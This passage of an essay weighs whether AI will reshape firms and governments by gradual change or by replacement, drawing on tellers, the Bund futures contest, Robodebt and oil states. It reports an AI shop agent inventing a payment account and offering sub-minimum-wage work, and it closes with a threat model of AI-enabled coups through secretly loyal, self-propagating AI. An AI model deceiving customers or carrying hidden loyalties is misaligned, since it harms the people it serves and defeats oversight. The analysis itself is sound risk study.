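The timing is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. Banks might have opened many new branches even without cash machines. American states began relaxing their limits on branch locations in the 1970s, and in 1994 Congress let banks open branches across state lines. The population also grew by about half between 1970 and 2010. The later fall has other possible explanations. The financial crisis of 2008 led to mergers, and merged banks close branches that serve the same street. Low interest rates made customers' deposits less profitable, and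 the pandemic kept people at home. Customers could also bank from a computer years before they had smartphones. Counts of tellers differ depending on whether they include part-time staff. The University of Michigan calls the overall effect of cash machines on teller jobs unclear.

Still, the reversal in teller jobs weakens any forecast based on the first thirty or forty years. In 2010 an economist could have accurately cited four decades of growth in these jobs, but that growth came when customers had to go to a branch.

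### The London trading floor

London's futures exchange, LIFFE, lost its main German contract, the Bund future, to a rival that had been open for years. A Bund future is an agreement to buy or sell German government bonds at a set price on a set date. At LIFFE, traders stood in a pit and shouted prices to one another. The rival was the Deutsche Terminbörse, an electronic exchange that a consortium of German banks founded in 1990 and that later became part of Eurex. Its computers in Frankfurt matched orders that traders typed into terminals.

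| Date | Frankfurt's share of Bund futures trading |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 19% |
| 1993 | 24% |
| January 1997 | about 35% |
| 1997 as a whole | about 42% |
| January 1998 | more than half |
| March 1998 | about 70% |
| April 1998 | 81% |
| July 1998 | more than 95% |
| October 1998 | more than 99.9% |

The figures for 1991 and all of 1997 come from Sarkar and Tozzi's *Electronic Trading on Futures Exchanges* (1998), and those for March and April 1998 come from The Independent. The rest come from Pirrong's *Bund for Glory, or It's a Long Way to Tip a Market* (2005).

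Frankfurt reached 90% in the summer of 1998, about 17 years earlier than a Fisher–Pry forecast based on its growth between 1991 and January 1997 would have predicted. In that earlier period, *b* was about 0.15 a year, close to the tractor's. Between March and July 1998, it was about 6 a year, some forty times its earlier value.

The growth rate changed because traders want to be where other traders are. In a busy market they can buy or sell large amounts without moving the price much. This kept business in London as long as London was bigger, and then drew it to Frankfurt once Frankfurt caught up. The German banks had helped the new exchange in its early years by sending it their own orders. The exchange also placed terminals in London from 1996, and American regulators allowed its terminals in 1997.

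In January 1998 Frankfurt abolished several fixed charges and capped its trading fees. Its market share rose by 17 percentage points that month, the largest jump of the contest. London did not cut its own fees until 27 March, when it had only about 30% of the market. Pirrong estimates that a difference of around 3% in total trading costs was enough to tip the market. London was badly placed to compete on price because labour and equipment for a trade cost about three times as much on a floor as on an electronic exchange.

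Geels and Schot's account of substitution only partly fits this case. As they would expect, the new system was ready and had powerful backers. But a change in fees set off the final shift, and there was no event comparable to the opening of the Suez Canal. The European currency union, due in 1999, could count as outside pressure, though that term is so broad that it would be hard to find a case without any.

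The change was easier to see in market shares than in the quality of trading. Pirrong found that the gap between buying and selling prices in London hardly widened until London's share had fallen below 20%. The amount that traders could buy or sell before the price moved began to fall clearly in March. Until then, a customer on the London floor would have found the service about as good as before.

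Experts also had trouble predicting the switch. Sarkar and Tozzi, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in January 1998, knew that Frankfurt had been gaining and that its fees were lower. But they thought trading floors were still the best place for very active contracts, and they did not expect computers to match floor traders at large and complex trades "anytime soon". That same month, most trading in the Bund future, one of the most heavily traded contracts in the world, moved to Frankfurt's computers.

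Euromoney reported that in March the German exchange bought a full-page newspaper advertisement that began "Sorry Liffe". When the June contract expired, London's traders held a minute's silence. The Independent reported that about 31,000 new contracts traded in London that day, mostly carried over from the old contract, compared with more than 270,800 in Frankfurt.

LIFFE survived because it still dominated trading in short-term interest rates, a success its spokesperson credited to the trading floor. But later in 1998 The Independent reported that LIFFE planned to introduce its own electronic system by the middle of 1999. Losing one market to a rival had pushed the exchange to change how it ran the others. An automated insurer would put the same pressure on an older insurer.

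### Speed and visibility

The slowest of these changes took place inside an existing company, and the fastest was a shift between two competing ones. The difference in speed has more to do with how much had to change at once than with whether the old system was modified or replaced. AT&T had to rebuild exchanges, supply new telephones and reorganise its business city by city, while a bond trader who already had a terminal could send the next order to Frankfurt and change nothing else. Replacement can also be slow. The Frankfurt exchange spent seven years building a market before most traders moved, and steamships were limited to niche uses for decades.

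This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations will take decades to absorb AI. AT&T is a strong example, because even a rich, well-informed company could not simply insert a machine into its central task. But the founders of Frankfurt's exchange built a separate system around computers, so they did not need London to reorganise. Once that system was good enough, London's difficulty in changing became an advantage for Frankfurt. An old bank's difficulty in changing could help a new AI-only lender in the same way.

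Substitution was often hard to see early because the figures people watched most changed late. Farms kept nearly as many working horses as ever while breeders stopped raising replacements, and banks kept their tellers while cash machines changed what tellers did. Market share was a better guide in the Bund contest, but only for someone who knew that a slow rise could suddenly speed up. The figure that moved first is easy to pick only in hindsight. Horse breeding had fallen and recovered before, so someone in 1922 would have had to decide whether the latest fall meant the end of the farm horse or just a bad year for farm prices.

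All of these figures measure work or sales, not who made the decisions. There was little need to measure that, because people ran the new organisation every time. Farmers drove the tractors, and AT&T's managers decided which city to automate next. German bankers set up the Frankfurt exchange, and people at its terminals chose what to buy. Automatic telephone exchanges even gave callers more control, because they could dial a number without going through an operator. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the machines improved the systems that people used to reach their goals, and people still set the goals.

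These cases are therefore better evidence of how quickly organisations lose customers or workers than of how people might lose control. London's floor traders lost their livelihoods to competitors who answered to shareholders, courts and regulators. Their exchange could also switch to electronic trading, because electronic exchanges sold their systems to others. If an AI-only exchange had taken the business, London might still have bought similar software, but that would not have given people back control of the market.

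The recovery of employment after telephone switching was automated is also hard to extend to AI. Young women who could no longer become operators found work as secretaries and clerks because the switching machine could only connect calls. An AI that replaced operators might be able to do those jobs too.

Among those affected by these changes, only the horses resemble people who have lost control. They did not own the farms or choose the tractors, and farmers bred and fed them mainly for their work. Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions treat people well largely because they need people's work too. When farmers no longer needed the horses, many kept their old ones out of affection, and few raised new ones. Most of the horses were not sent to slaughter. By 1999 the country again had more than 5 million horses, almost all for recreation. People start from a far stronger position than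 the horses did, since they own the firms and elect the governments that decide how to use AI.

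## Which route AI is taking in business so far

Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, came into wide use only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so its record in business is much shorter than that of the tractor or the telephone exchange. But economists have long measured how much an industry changes inside its surviving firms and how much through new firms displacing old ones. Their results for earlier decades show which route has been more common, and their method shows what to look for with AI.

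### Splitting an industry's growth

Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006) used the standard method in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*. It divides the growth of an industry's average productivity into five parts. Let *s* be a firm's share of the industry, *p* its productivity and *P* the industry's average. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the start and end of the period, and Δ is the change between them. *C* stands for continuing firms, *N* for new ones and *X* for those that exit. In the form that Smith, Blackwood and colleagues (2024) give in *Productivity Dispersion and Structural Change in Retail Trade*,

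Δ*P* = Σ<sub>*C*</sub> *s*<sub>0</sub>Δ*p* + Σ<sub>*C*</sub> (*p*<sub>0</sub> − *P*<sub>0</sub>)Δ*s* + Σ<sub>*C*</sub> Δ*p*Δ*s* + Σ<sub>*N*</sub> *s*<sub>1</sub>(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *P*<sub>0</sub>) − Σ<sub>*X*</sub> *s*<sub>0</sub>(*p*<sub>0</sub> − *P*<sub>0</sub>).

Suppose an industry starts with three banks, and over ten years one closes and a new lender opens. Here productivity means loans per worker per month, and a lender's share is its share of the industry's workers.

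| Lender | Share at start | Loans per worker at start | Share at end | Loans per worker at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 50% | 10 | 40% | 12 |
| Bank B | 30% | 12 | 35% | 13 |
| Bank C | 20% | 7 | closed | closed |
| New lender | not yet open | not yet open | 25% | 16 |

The average rises from 10 loans per worker to 13.35. The five terms account for the increase of 3.35 as follows.

| Term | What it measures | Calculation | Result |
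|---|---|---|---|
| Within | Survivors' own improvement | 0.50 × 2 + 0.30 × 1 | 1.30 |
| Between | Growth of survivors that were already above average | 0 × (−0.10) + 2 × 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Cross | Whether the survivors that improved also grew | 2 × (−0.10) + 1 × 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Entry | New firms that are better than the old average | 0.25 × (16 − 10) | 1.50 |
| Exit | Closure of firms that were below average | −0.20 × (7 − 10) | 0.60 |

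Entry and exit account for 2.10 of the 3.35, or 63%. They correspond roughly to replacement, while the within term corresponds to incremental modification. The cross term is negative because Bank A improved while shrinking, which could happen if software let a bank make more loans with fewer people.

### Shops, factories and the whole economy

Foster and colleagues found that virtually all the growth in labour productivity in American retail in the 1990s came from new stores displacing much less productive ones that closed. In an earlier study of American factories, covering 1977 to 1987, they attributed only about a quarter of productivity growth to plants opening and closing, and about half to improvements inside surviving plants. One likely reason for the difference is that a factory can install a better machine, while a small independent shop cannot easily acquire a national chain's warehouses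 and buying power.

Smith and colleagues later extended the retail figures to 2017, using newer definitions of the industry.

| Source of retail productivity growth | 1987–1997 | 1997–2007 | 2007–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving stores | 20% | 42% | 43% |
| New stores | 53% | 44% | 18% |
| Closures | 27% | 14% | 39% |

Most of the productivity growth from new stores came from those opened by existing firms. In the first decade, these stores supplied about 43% of all productivity growth, while the stores of newly founded firms supplied about 10%. Chains expanded first and then made their existing stores more productive. So a town's new competitor could be an established company from elsewhere. AI could spread in the same way, and a local bank could lose borrowers to a large bank that is based in another region and automated earlier.

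The distinction between stores and firms also helps to explain why a finding for the whole economy seems to contradict the one for retail. *How Destructive is Innovation?* (Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow, 2019) found that most growth in American private businesses outside farming from 1983 to 2013 came from firms at least five years old. The paper counts a new store opened by an established chain as growth by an existing firm.

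Garcia-Macia and colleagues had no data on which firms' products had displaced others, so they inferred this from changes in employment. A firm that takes over a rival's product should grow sharply, and the rival should shrink sharply. A firm that improves its own product should usually change size by less. Many of the recorded changes were small, so they concluded that firms' improvements to their own products supplied 59% of productivity growth in the first of the three decades, 64% in the second and 73% in the third. Creative destruction, in which one firm takes over another's product by improving on it, supplied 28%, 28% and 23%. The rest came from entirely new products.

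Employment data may hide some creative destruction. The economists checked this in manufacturing by calculating how many people each firm would have employed if only its productivity had mattered. In that calculation, firms that grew less than threefold accounted for 32% of job creation, compared with 50% in the actual employment records. Modification has still been the more common route across the American economy, but replacement can dominate an industry for a decade, as it did in retail.

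### New firms built around AI

The best evidence on entry is about how AI-native firms are organised. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, studied startups that went through Y Combinator, a Californian startup investor, between 2020 and 2024, along with American firms that first raised venture capital in those years. They identified the firms built around AI and matched all the startups to records of their staff. The Y Combinator sample had nearly 2,900 startups and the broader one tens of thousands, according to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*

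The average AI-native startup in the Y Combinator sample had about 13 workers, compared with 42 at other startups. Much of this gap reflects differences in industry and age, but AI-native startups were still 25% smaller than others in the same industry and cohort. In the broader sample, they were 12% smaller. The shares of entry-level workers and managers on their staff were each about 15% lower than at other startups, while the share of engineers was 13% higher. Investors still valued AI-native startups about as highly as the others. In the broader sample, their value per employee was 76% higher.

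Kim and Koning distinguish two ways AI could make a firm smaller. Its staff could use AI tools to work faster, or the firm could build AI into what it sells. AI-native firms' job advertisements named tools such as Cursor, which helps people write code, about 2.6 times as often as other firms' advertisements did. But HCAMag reports that naming these tools more often did not predict a smaller staff once Kim and Koning accounted for other differences. Firms that built AI into their products employed about ten fewer people than comparable firms. The difference was largest in services such as tutoring and customer support, where AI-native firms had roughly 30% as many staff as their peers.

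One example is FazeShift, whose team of ten sends invoices and collects payments for other companies. A conventional supplier would need many more people. If FazeShift takes a customer from such a supplier, it replaces the supplier. If the customer used to do this work itself, FazeShift modifies the customer's finance department, since the customer still bills in its own name. In both cases, FazeShift appears in the statistics as one small new firm, while the effect on human work appears at the supplier or the customer.

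Kim and Koning's results are correlations, and a high valuation reflects what investors expect a firm to earn, which may be very different from the business it has taken from older firms so far. Small staffs at individual startups also don't necessarily mean fewer jobs overall. In *Prompted to Start*, Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) found 20% more startup formation in industries whose tasks are more exposed to generative AI than in less exposed ones. The new startups were smaller, but together they raised employment and wages in their industries and created jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI. A growing share of them sold new AI products instead of only automating their own operations.

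Other researchers are less optimistic about jobs. In UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* (2026), Simintzi discusses a paper on startups exposed to generative AI and summarises its message as "not more jobs, but more firms". She adds that younger people already employed at these startups are worse off. Even by her account, new firms have so far added to the number of firms, and neither piece of research shows them driving older firms out of business.

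New firms also need time to learn how to use AI. *Mapping AI into Production* describes an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, some of which were told how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. The startups that received this information found 44% more uses for AI than the rest. If young, ambitious firms were missing so many uses, a new lender's lack of old habits may give it less of a head start over an old bank than expected.

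### Businesses that AI runs by itself

AI-only firms can spread only if AI can manage a business. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, tried this on a small scale in Project Vend. For about a month in the spring of 2025, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose what to stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages, while people from Andon Labs filled the fridge.

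That June, Anthropic reported that the shop had lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost and let customers talk it into discounts. When someone offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15, Claude replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

Anthropic then tried newer models, gave them better tools for tracking stock and customers, and added a second AI agent as chief executive. In December 2025 it reported that the shop rarely had loss-making weeks any more. It credited fixed procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, more than the AI chief executive. The agents still made mistakes that could have had legal consequences. They were keen to agree a fixed price for onions to be delivered later, until an employee pointed out that American law bans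 onion futures. They also offered someone a security job at less than California's minimum wage. Late that year, reporters at The Wall Street Journal tested a similar machine, and staff there persuaded it to give away nearly all its stock.

Many of these failures came from the AI's eagerness to please customers, who were often trying to trick it for fun. A real shop would face fewer pranks but more fraud. The models are much better now, so the trials are weak evidence about what AI could manage at the end of 2026. They are stronger evidence about what such a business needs from people, since even the profitable version relied on human employees to handle the goods and on a company to own the business and answer for its contracts.

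### Existing companies that hand work to AI

Evidence of change inside existing firms is easier to find. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) reports on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study of more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. Between 2023 and 2025, according to MIT Sloan, the researchers interviewed executives introducing generative AI, managers overseeing it and employees using it.

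They found that people were moving from doing tasks to supervising them. At one insurer, field staff used to search through manuals to judge the risk of a property. The company wanted AI to assemble the information and suggest an assessment for the staff to review. The drug company Bristol Myers Squibb hoped to use AI to draft applications for approval of new medicines. Drug companies had already cut the time for this work from as much as 12 months to about six, and Bristol Myers Squibb aimed for three or four. Its staff would still need to know what a good application looked like.

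These changes resemble the early steps at the home insurer described above, where claims handlers still made the decisions but began with the software's suggestion. But the MIT study does not show that the later steps must follow. Armstrong and Shah found no consistent effect on the skills that jobs required, and employers had considerable freedom in how they used the tools. One technology company let a language model sort customers' questions but not answer them, because the company could not predict exactly what the model would write. A simpler program then sent a prepared answer to each kind of question.

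Some companies became more dependent on outside suppliers. Many built their own AI tools at first but increasingly bought them, which gave them less reason to develop their own expertise. Suppliers also added some AI features to software that companies already used, so neither managers nor workers could choose whether to adopt them. A company in this position may lose some effective authority to its software suppliers without deciding to delegate anything.

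Large companies have also cut staff and cited AI as a reason. HCAMag lists Block, a payments company that reduced its workforce from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000, and Salesforce, a business software company that cut 4,000 customer support jobs. These are cases of within-firm displacement if the companies' explanations are right. But executives may prefer to cite AI rather than weak sales or earlier overhiring, so the announcements alone don't show how many jobs AI replaced.

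AI developers have gone further than most companies in handing over their core work to AI. Alphabet reported in 2026 that AI generated half of Google's new code. Evaluators from METR tried to measure how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. Over 11 weeks from August to October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied internal data and interviewed around 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

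METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled rests mainly on an index that combines models' scores on many tests. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of this acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

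The tests mostly have clear answers, so the result may not carry over to messier work. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because the company thought it could help other developers move faster.

Anthropic is a clear case of incremental modification, since the same company develops the models while AI does more of the work. A faster pace does not mean its staff have lost control, but they may have been slow to recognise how much had changed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's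 own early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Why adoption and labour's share do not identify a route

About half of American workers reported using AI in January 2026, according to a survey that Armstrong and Shah cite. This shows that AI is widespread, but a rise in the figure could come from either route. Suppose two banks have 100 workers each, and everyone at the first uses AI while nobody at the second does, so adoption is 50%. If the second bank gives AI to half its staff, adoption rises to 75%. Adoption also rises to about 75% if the second bank gives AI to nobody but loses customers to a lender with no employees and lays off 67 people, because 100 of the remaining 133 workers use AI. The new lender would not appear in the figure because it has no workers to survey.

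Labour's share of national income has the same weakness. Kulveit and colleagues put it at about 60% for the United States, citing a 2024 source. The share would fall to 50% if every firm cut its wage bill from 60% of its income to 50%, or if half of all business moved to new firms that spent only 40% of their income on wages while the old firms still spent 60%. It can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as higher rents or less competition.

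### What would settle the question

The evidence so far points to incremental modification. Large companies are handing tasks to AI and in some cases cutting staff, while AI-native firms are numerous, small and still run by people. No study described here finds that these firms have taken a large share of an established industry's customers. Earlier American productivity growth also came mostly from within existing firms.

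The case is weaker than it looks because the researchers' choice of samples partly determined which route they could find. The MIT researchers visited existing companies, so they could observe modification but were unlikely to see a company disappear. Kim and Koning studied startups but did not follow the older firms that might be losing business to them. Replacement could also begin with little warning, as it does in Imas and colleagues' model and did in London's Bund market. Its absence today is therefore weak evidence that it will stay absent over the next few years.

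Statistical agencies could settle much of this by linking records of firms' sales, staff and use of AI over several years. Economists could then apply Foster and colleagues' method to industries such as lending, insurance and customer support to see how much of the change came from entry and exit. They would also need to know who bought from the new firms, to separate startups that compete with old companies from those that supply them. Takeovers would complicate the count, because if a bank bought an AI-native lender, the lender's growth would look like the bank's own improvement. When Garcia-Macia and colleagues left out workplaces that had changed owners, the five-year job creation rate fell from 32.5% to 25.6%.

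The method would need adjusting for AI-only firms. In the lending example, the new firm makes about 30% of all loans by the end. If it employed nobody, its share of the industry's workers would be zero and its loans per worker would be undefined, so the calculation would leave out the largest change in the industry. Economists would have to measure each firm's share by its sales and its productivity by its output per dollar spent.

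To learn who controls the firms, researchers would also need internal records that show, for example, how often staff reject the software's recommendations and whether their objections change the outcome. The MIT study comes closest because it interviewed people about how their work had changed, but most of the interviews took place before companies began to rely on AI agents that can work for long periods without supervision.

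## How the two routes differ for governments

A rival can't set up beside a state the way a new lender can set up beside a bank, because a state claims the sole right to make laws, raise taxes and use force within its borders. An outsider can replace a state only by conquering it, seizing it in a coup, or privately providing what it does until people stop relying on the public version. Modification takes much less effort, because a ministry can hand its work to AI through an ordinary purchase.

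Claimants can't leave a badly automated benefits office the way customers can leave a badly automated bank. A ministry can also refuse to automate for decades without closing, much as AT&T could while it was a monopoly. Kulveit and colleagues expect the pressure on governments to automate to come partly from abroad, since a country that relies on people for defence and economic planning may fall behind one that gives more power to AI. They also expect rulers to like AI officials because they would not take bribes or build a following of their own.

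### Why governments have needed their citizens

States, like firms, serve people partly because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues describe three ways in which states depend on their citizens. Citizens' taxes pay for the government, so it gains when they are skilled and productive. Even a totalitarian ruler needs guards, soldiers and police, who come from the population and may refuse to fire on it. Officials and judges apply the law with some discretion, and can soften an order or decline to carry it out.

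Drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that states' need for capable workers and willing soldiers helped to create schools and voting rights. AI could make governments less dependent on people while elections continue as before. Legislators might ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government would lose little revenue by neglecting its schools. If machines did most of the policing, the government would have less reason to fear that the police would change sides.

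Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that if output and military strength no longer depended on the size of a country's population, the rich and powerful would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education, and no incentive to support a universal basic income. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic.

Governments already look after many people whose work they don't need. Pensioners mostly do no paid work, but politicians in democracies still compete for their support because they vote. Votes can therefore protect people with little economic leverage, at least while officials count the votes honestly and losing governments leave office. It is less clear whether they would keep doing so if most people's work were no longer needed.

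### What oil money did to other states

States that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, offer a partial test of what happens when a government doesn't need its citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues use them to show that such a government can become less responsive. It can also use the oil money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

Research is divided on whether resource income makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after allowing for income and other differences. But countries with oil may differ from others in ways that are hard to measure. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed individual countries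 over long periods, in some cases from 1800, and found that they generally did not become less democratic as their resource income grew.

Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that oil began to make transitions to democracy less likely only in the 1970s, once governments nationalised the industry and collected the money themselves. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries.

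If Andersen and Ross are right, much depends on who collects the profits from AI. A government that owned the AI systems or taxed them heavily could become independent of its citizens, as some oil states did. If the companies kept most of the profits and could threaten to move abroad, the government might come to depend on the companies instead.

The research also provides more evidence about autocracies that stayed autocratic than about democracies that decayed. Norway was an established democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and has remained one. It saves much of its oil revenue in a fund and still taxes its citizens heavily. A rich democracy that began to tax AI would start out more like Norway than Saudi Arabia. Oil is too mild a comparison in another respect, though. Oil can pay for soldiers and officials but can't do their jobs, so every oil state has still needed people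 to run it.

### How a government could lose its expertise

A government might also lose control without wanting to neglect its citizens. Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes how this could happen if a government habitually deals with visible crises at the expense of larger dangers that attract less attention.

Suppose an agency employs engineers to inspect flood defences. AI systems that select information for its emotional pull show ministers the latest flooded town rather than a report on a sea wall that may fail in ten years. Sahoo calls this salience capture. Ministers move money and engineers from inspection to relief, and the agency loses the specialists who could have planned ahead. Because of this loss of expertise, the "capacity cascade", nobody at the agency can question the AI's advice about which walls to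 rebuild, so the agency delegates more and employs still fewer engineers. Years later, the AI may still be following the priorities officials first gave it, with no one left who could work out better ones. Sahoo calls this value lock-in.

Sahoo turns part of the argument into an equation. Let *C* be people's capacity to challenge the AI's recommendations and *D* the share of decisions that they delegate. From one year to the next,

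*C*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *C*<sub>*t*</sub>(1 − *δD*<sub>*t*</sub> − *α*),

where *δ* is the loss caused by delegation and *α* is the loss from lack of practice, which applies only in years when people leave their capacity unused. Sahoo sets *δ* at 0.08 and *α* at 0.09. An agency that delegated half its decisions and never practised would lose 13% of its capacity a year, and would have about 12% left after 15 years. In Sahoo's simulations, a government passes the point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after anything from 8 to 50 years with other values of *δ* and *α*.

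Every simulation reaches this point, which Sahoo takes as a sign that the result is robust. But the equation doesn't allow capacity to grow, for instance through hiring or training, so changing *δ* and *α* mostly changes when the simulations reach it.

The historical evidence is weak too. Sahoo estimates that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and describes this as a fall from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending. Those percentages can't be right, because the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, and $150 billion is roughly 5% of that.

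Crises can also increase a government's capacity. After the North Sea flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, the Dutch government spent decades building dams and storm barriers. The paper is most useful for explaining how losing expertise and delegating more could reinforce each other, but it gives little reason to believe any particular date.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

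Australia's Robodebt scheme showed what can happen when a government takes officials out of a decision, even with much simpler technology. The Department of Human Services paid benefits according to what a person earned in each fortnight. From about July 2015 to November 2019, it used an automated system to look for overpayments. The system spread a person's income from tax records evenly over the fortnights in a period and compared the result with what the person had declared. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why, and anyone who could not owed the department a debt.

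Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully declaring no income. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so under the system she would seem to have hidden A$1,000 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits.

The department had averaged incomes before, but with people involved. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* explains that full automation was meant to let the department pursue as many debts in a week as it usually had in a year. By Christmas 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that the letters at times gave no telephone number, and they didn't explain how the department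 had calculated the debt.

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to Justice Beach's 2026 judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking money from their benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. SBS News (2026), in *Robodebt victims share in millions...*, reports that some people went without food and some died by suicide.

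In late 2014, government lawyers had advised that averaging might not be lawful. A note to ministers in February 2015 said that the plan would need new legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet left out averaging and falsely stated that the method of calculation would not change. Beach adds that the government carried on even though the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed individual cases, ruled against averaging many times.

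Under pressure from legal action, the government announced in November 2019 that it would stop raising debts on averaging alone. About a week later it conceded in the Federal Court that it had acted unlawfully towards Deanna Amato. Victoria Legal Aid's *I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice* (2019) describes her test case. A class action that began on 19 November 2019 led to a settlement in 2021 of A$112 million on top of refunds.

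The public inquiry, a royal commission that sat from 2022 to 2023, came too late to stop the scheme, but it gave claimants new evidence. When the Federal Court of Australia approved the first settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judge had seen little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. The commission then published thousands of documents, which the claimants used to argue that some officials had known or had been recklessly indifferent. In June 2026, Justice Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the package that included the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

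Robodebt was a case of incremental modification, because the same department kept its legal powers while software took over a judgement that staff used to make. The software did simple arithmetic, and ministers could have switched it off at any time in those four years, so people never lost control to it. The recipients did lose control, because they could not get anyone to look at their cases. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission calling the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did".

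The recipients had little economic leverage, but the courts still protected them. This supports the view that legal rights can work without economic power, though the protection took more than four years to arrive. The simplicity of the error helped, because anyone with payslips could show that the average was wrong. A claimant would find it much harder to challenge an AI system that weighed thousands of facts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and consider giving a public body the power to audit them.

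### Private systems and the taxi commissions

Private companies can replace parts of a government without challenging the whole. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), the economist Samuel Hammond argues that they will do so if AI changes society faster than governments can adapt. Many public regulators exist because customers can't easily tell whether a restaurant is clean or a driver is safe. If AI can monitor such things cheaply, people may trust a private platform's checks more than an inspector's occasional visit. Hammond imagines business disputes moving from overloaded courts to AI arbitrators in the 2030s, and neighbourhoods buying their own drones and cameras. The federal government survives in this scenario but contracts out more and more of its work.

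Hammond's recent example is ride-hailing. City commissions used to control taxis through licences and fixed fares. Companies such as Uber track each journey, ask passengers to rate drivers and set prices by algorithm. Hammond writes that taxis' share of trips in New York fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, which moved governance of the market from a public commission to private platforms.

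Trip records from the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission support the direction of this claim but not the size of the fall.

| | January 2015 | January 2020 | January 2021 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | 14.3 million | 6.9 million | 1.4 million | 3.1 million |
| Trips through apps | 2.0 million (Uber only) | 20.6 million | 11.9 million | 18.5 million |
| Taxis' share of these trips | 88% | 25% | 11% | 15% |

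Taxis' share fell to about a quarter in five years. It came close to 10% only during the pandemic, when few people were travelling to Manhattan's offices and theatres, and then partly recovered.

The claim about governance is also too strong. Ride-hailing companies replaced taxis for most journeys, but they did not replace the commission, which licenses their drivers and cars too. In 2018 the city stopped issuing most new licences for these cars, and the commission set a minimum pay rate for their drivers. The companies took over everyday tasks such as setting fares and dealing with rude drivers, while the commission kept the power to decide who could work and on what terms.

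A city government could keep its power over cars because they have to use the city's streets, where the police can stop them. A government would have less control over an AI arbitrator that ran on computers abroad, though the winner of a dispute might still need a local court to make the loser pay. Private systems may therefore take over much of regulation before they can enforce the results without the state.

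### Seizing a state with fewer accomplices

Coups have always needed cooperation. In the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin, but civil servants refused to follow orders and a general strike shut down the city. The coup collapsed within days. Soviet hardliners also failed to take power in August 1991, after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this need for cooperation. With enough AI systems that surpass leading human experts at work such as military strategy, hacking and weapons design, a small group, or even one person, could do what used to take thousands of willing soldiers and officials.

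A person or small group could use AI to seize power in several ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI that obeyed him personally, even when his orders were illegal. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a system to serve them while it appeared to serve its users. If that system later helped to build its successors, it could give them the same hidden loyalty, including those that ran the army's software. Or the leaders of a company or government could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, leaving their opponents with weaker AI.

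The first two methods depend on earlier modification. An army has to hand over its weapons and logistics to AI before anyone can seize power by controlling that AI. The army would keep its name, ranks and chain of command during this handover, and each purchase might look like a sensible response to a foreign rival. A coup could then happen very quickly.

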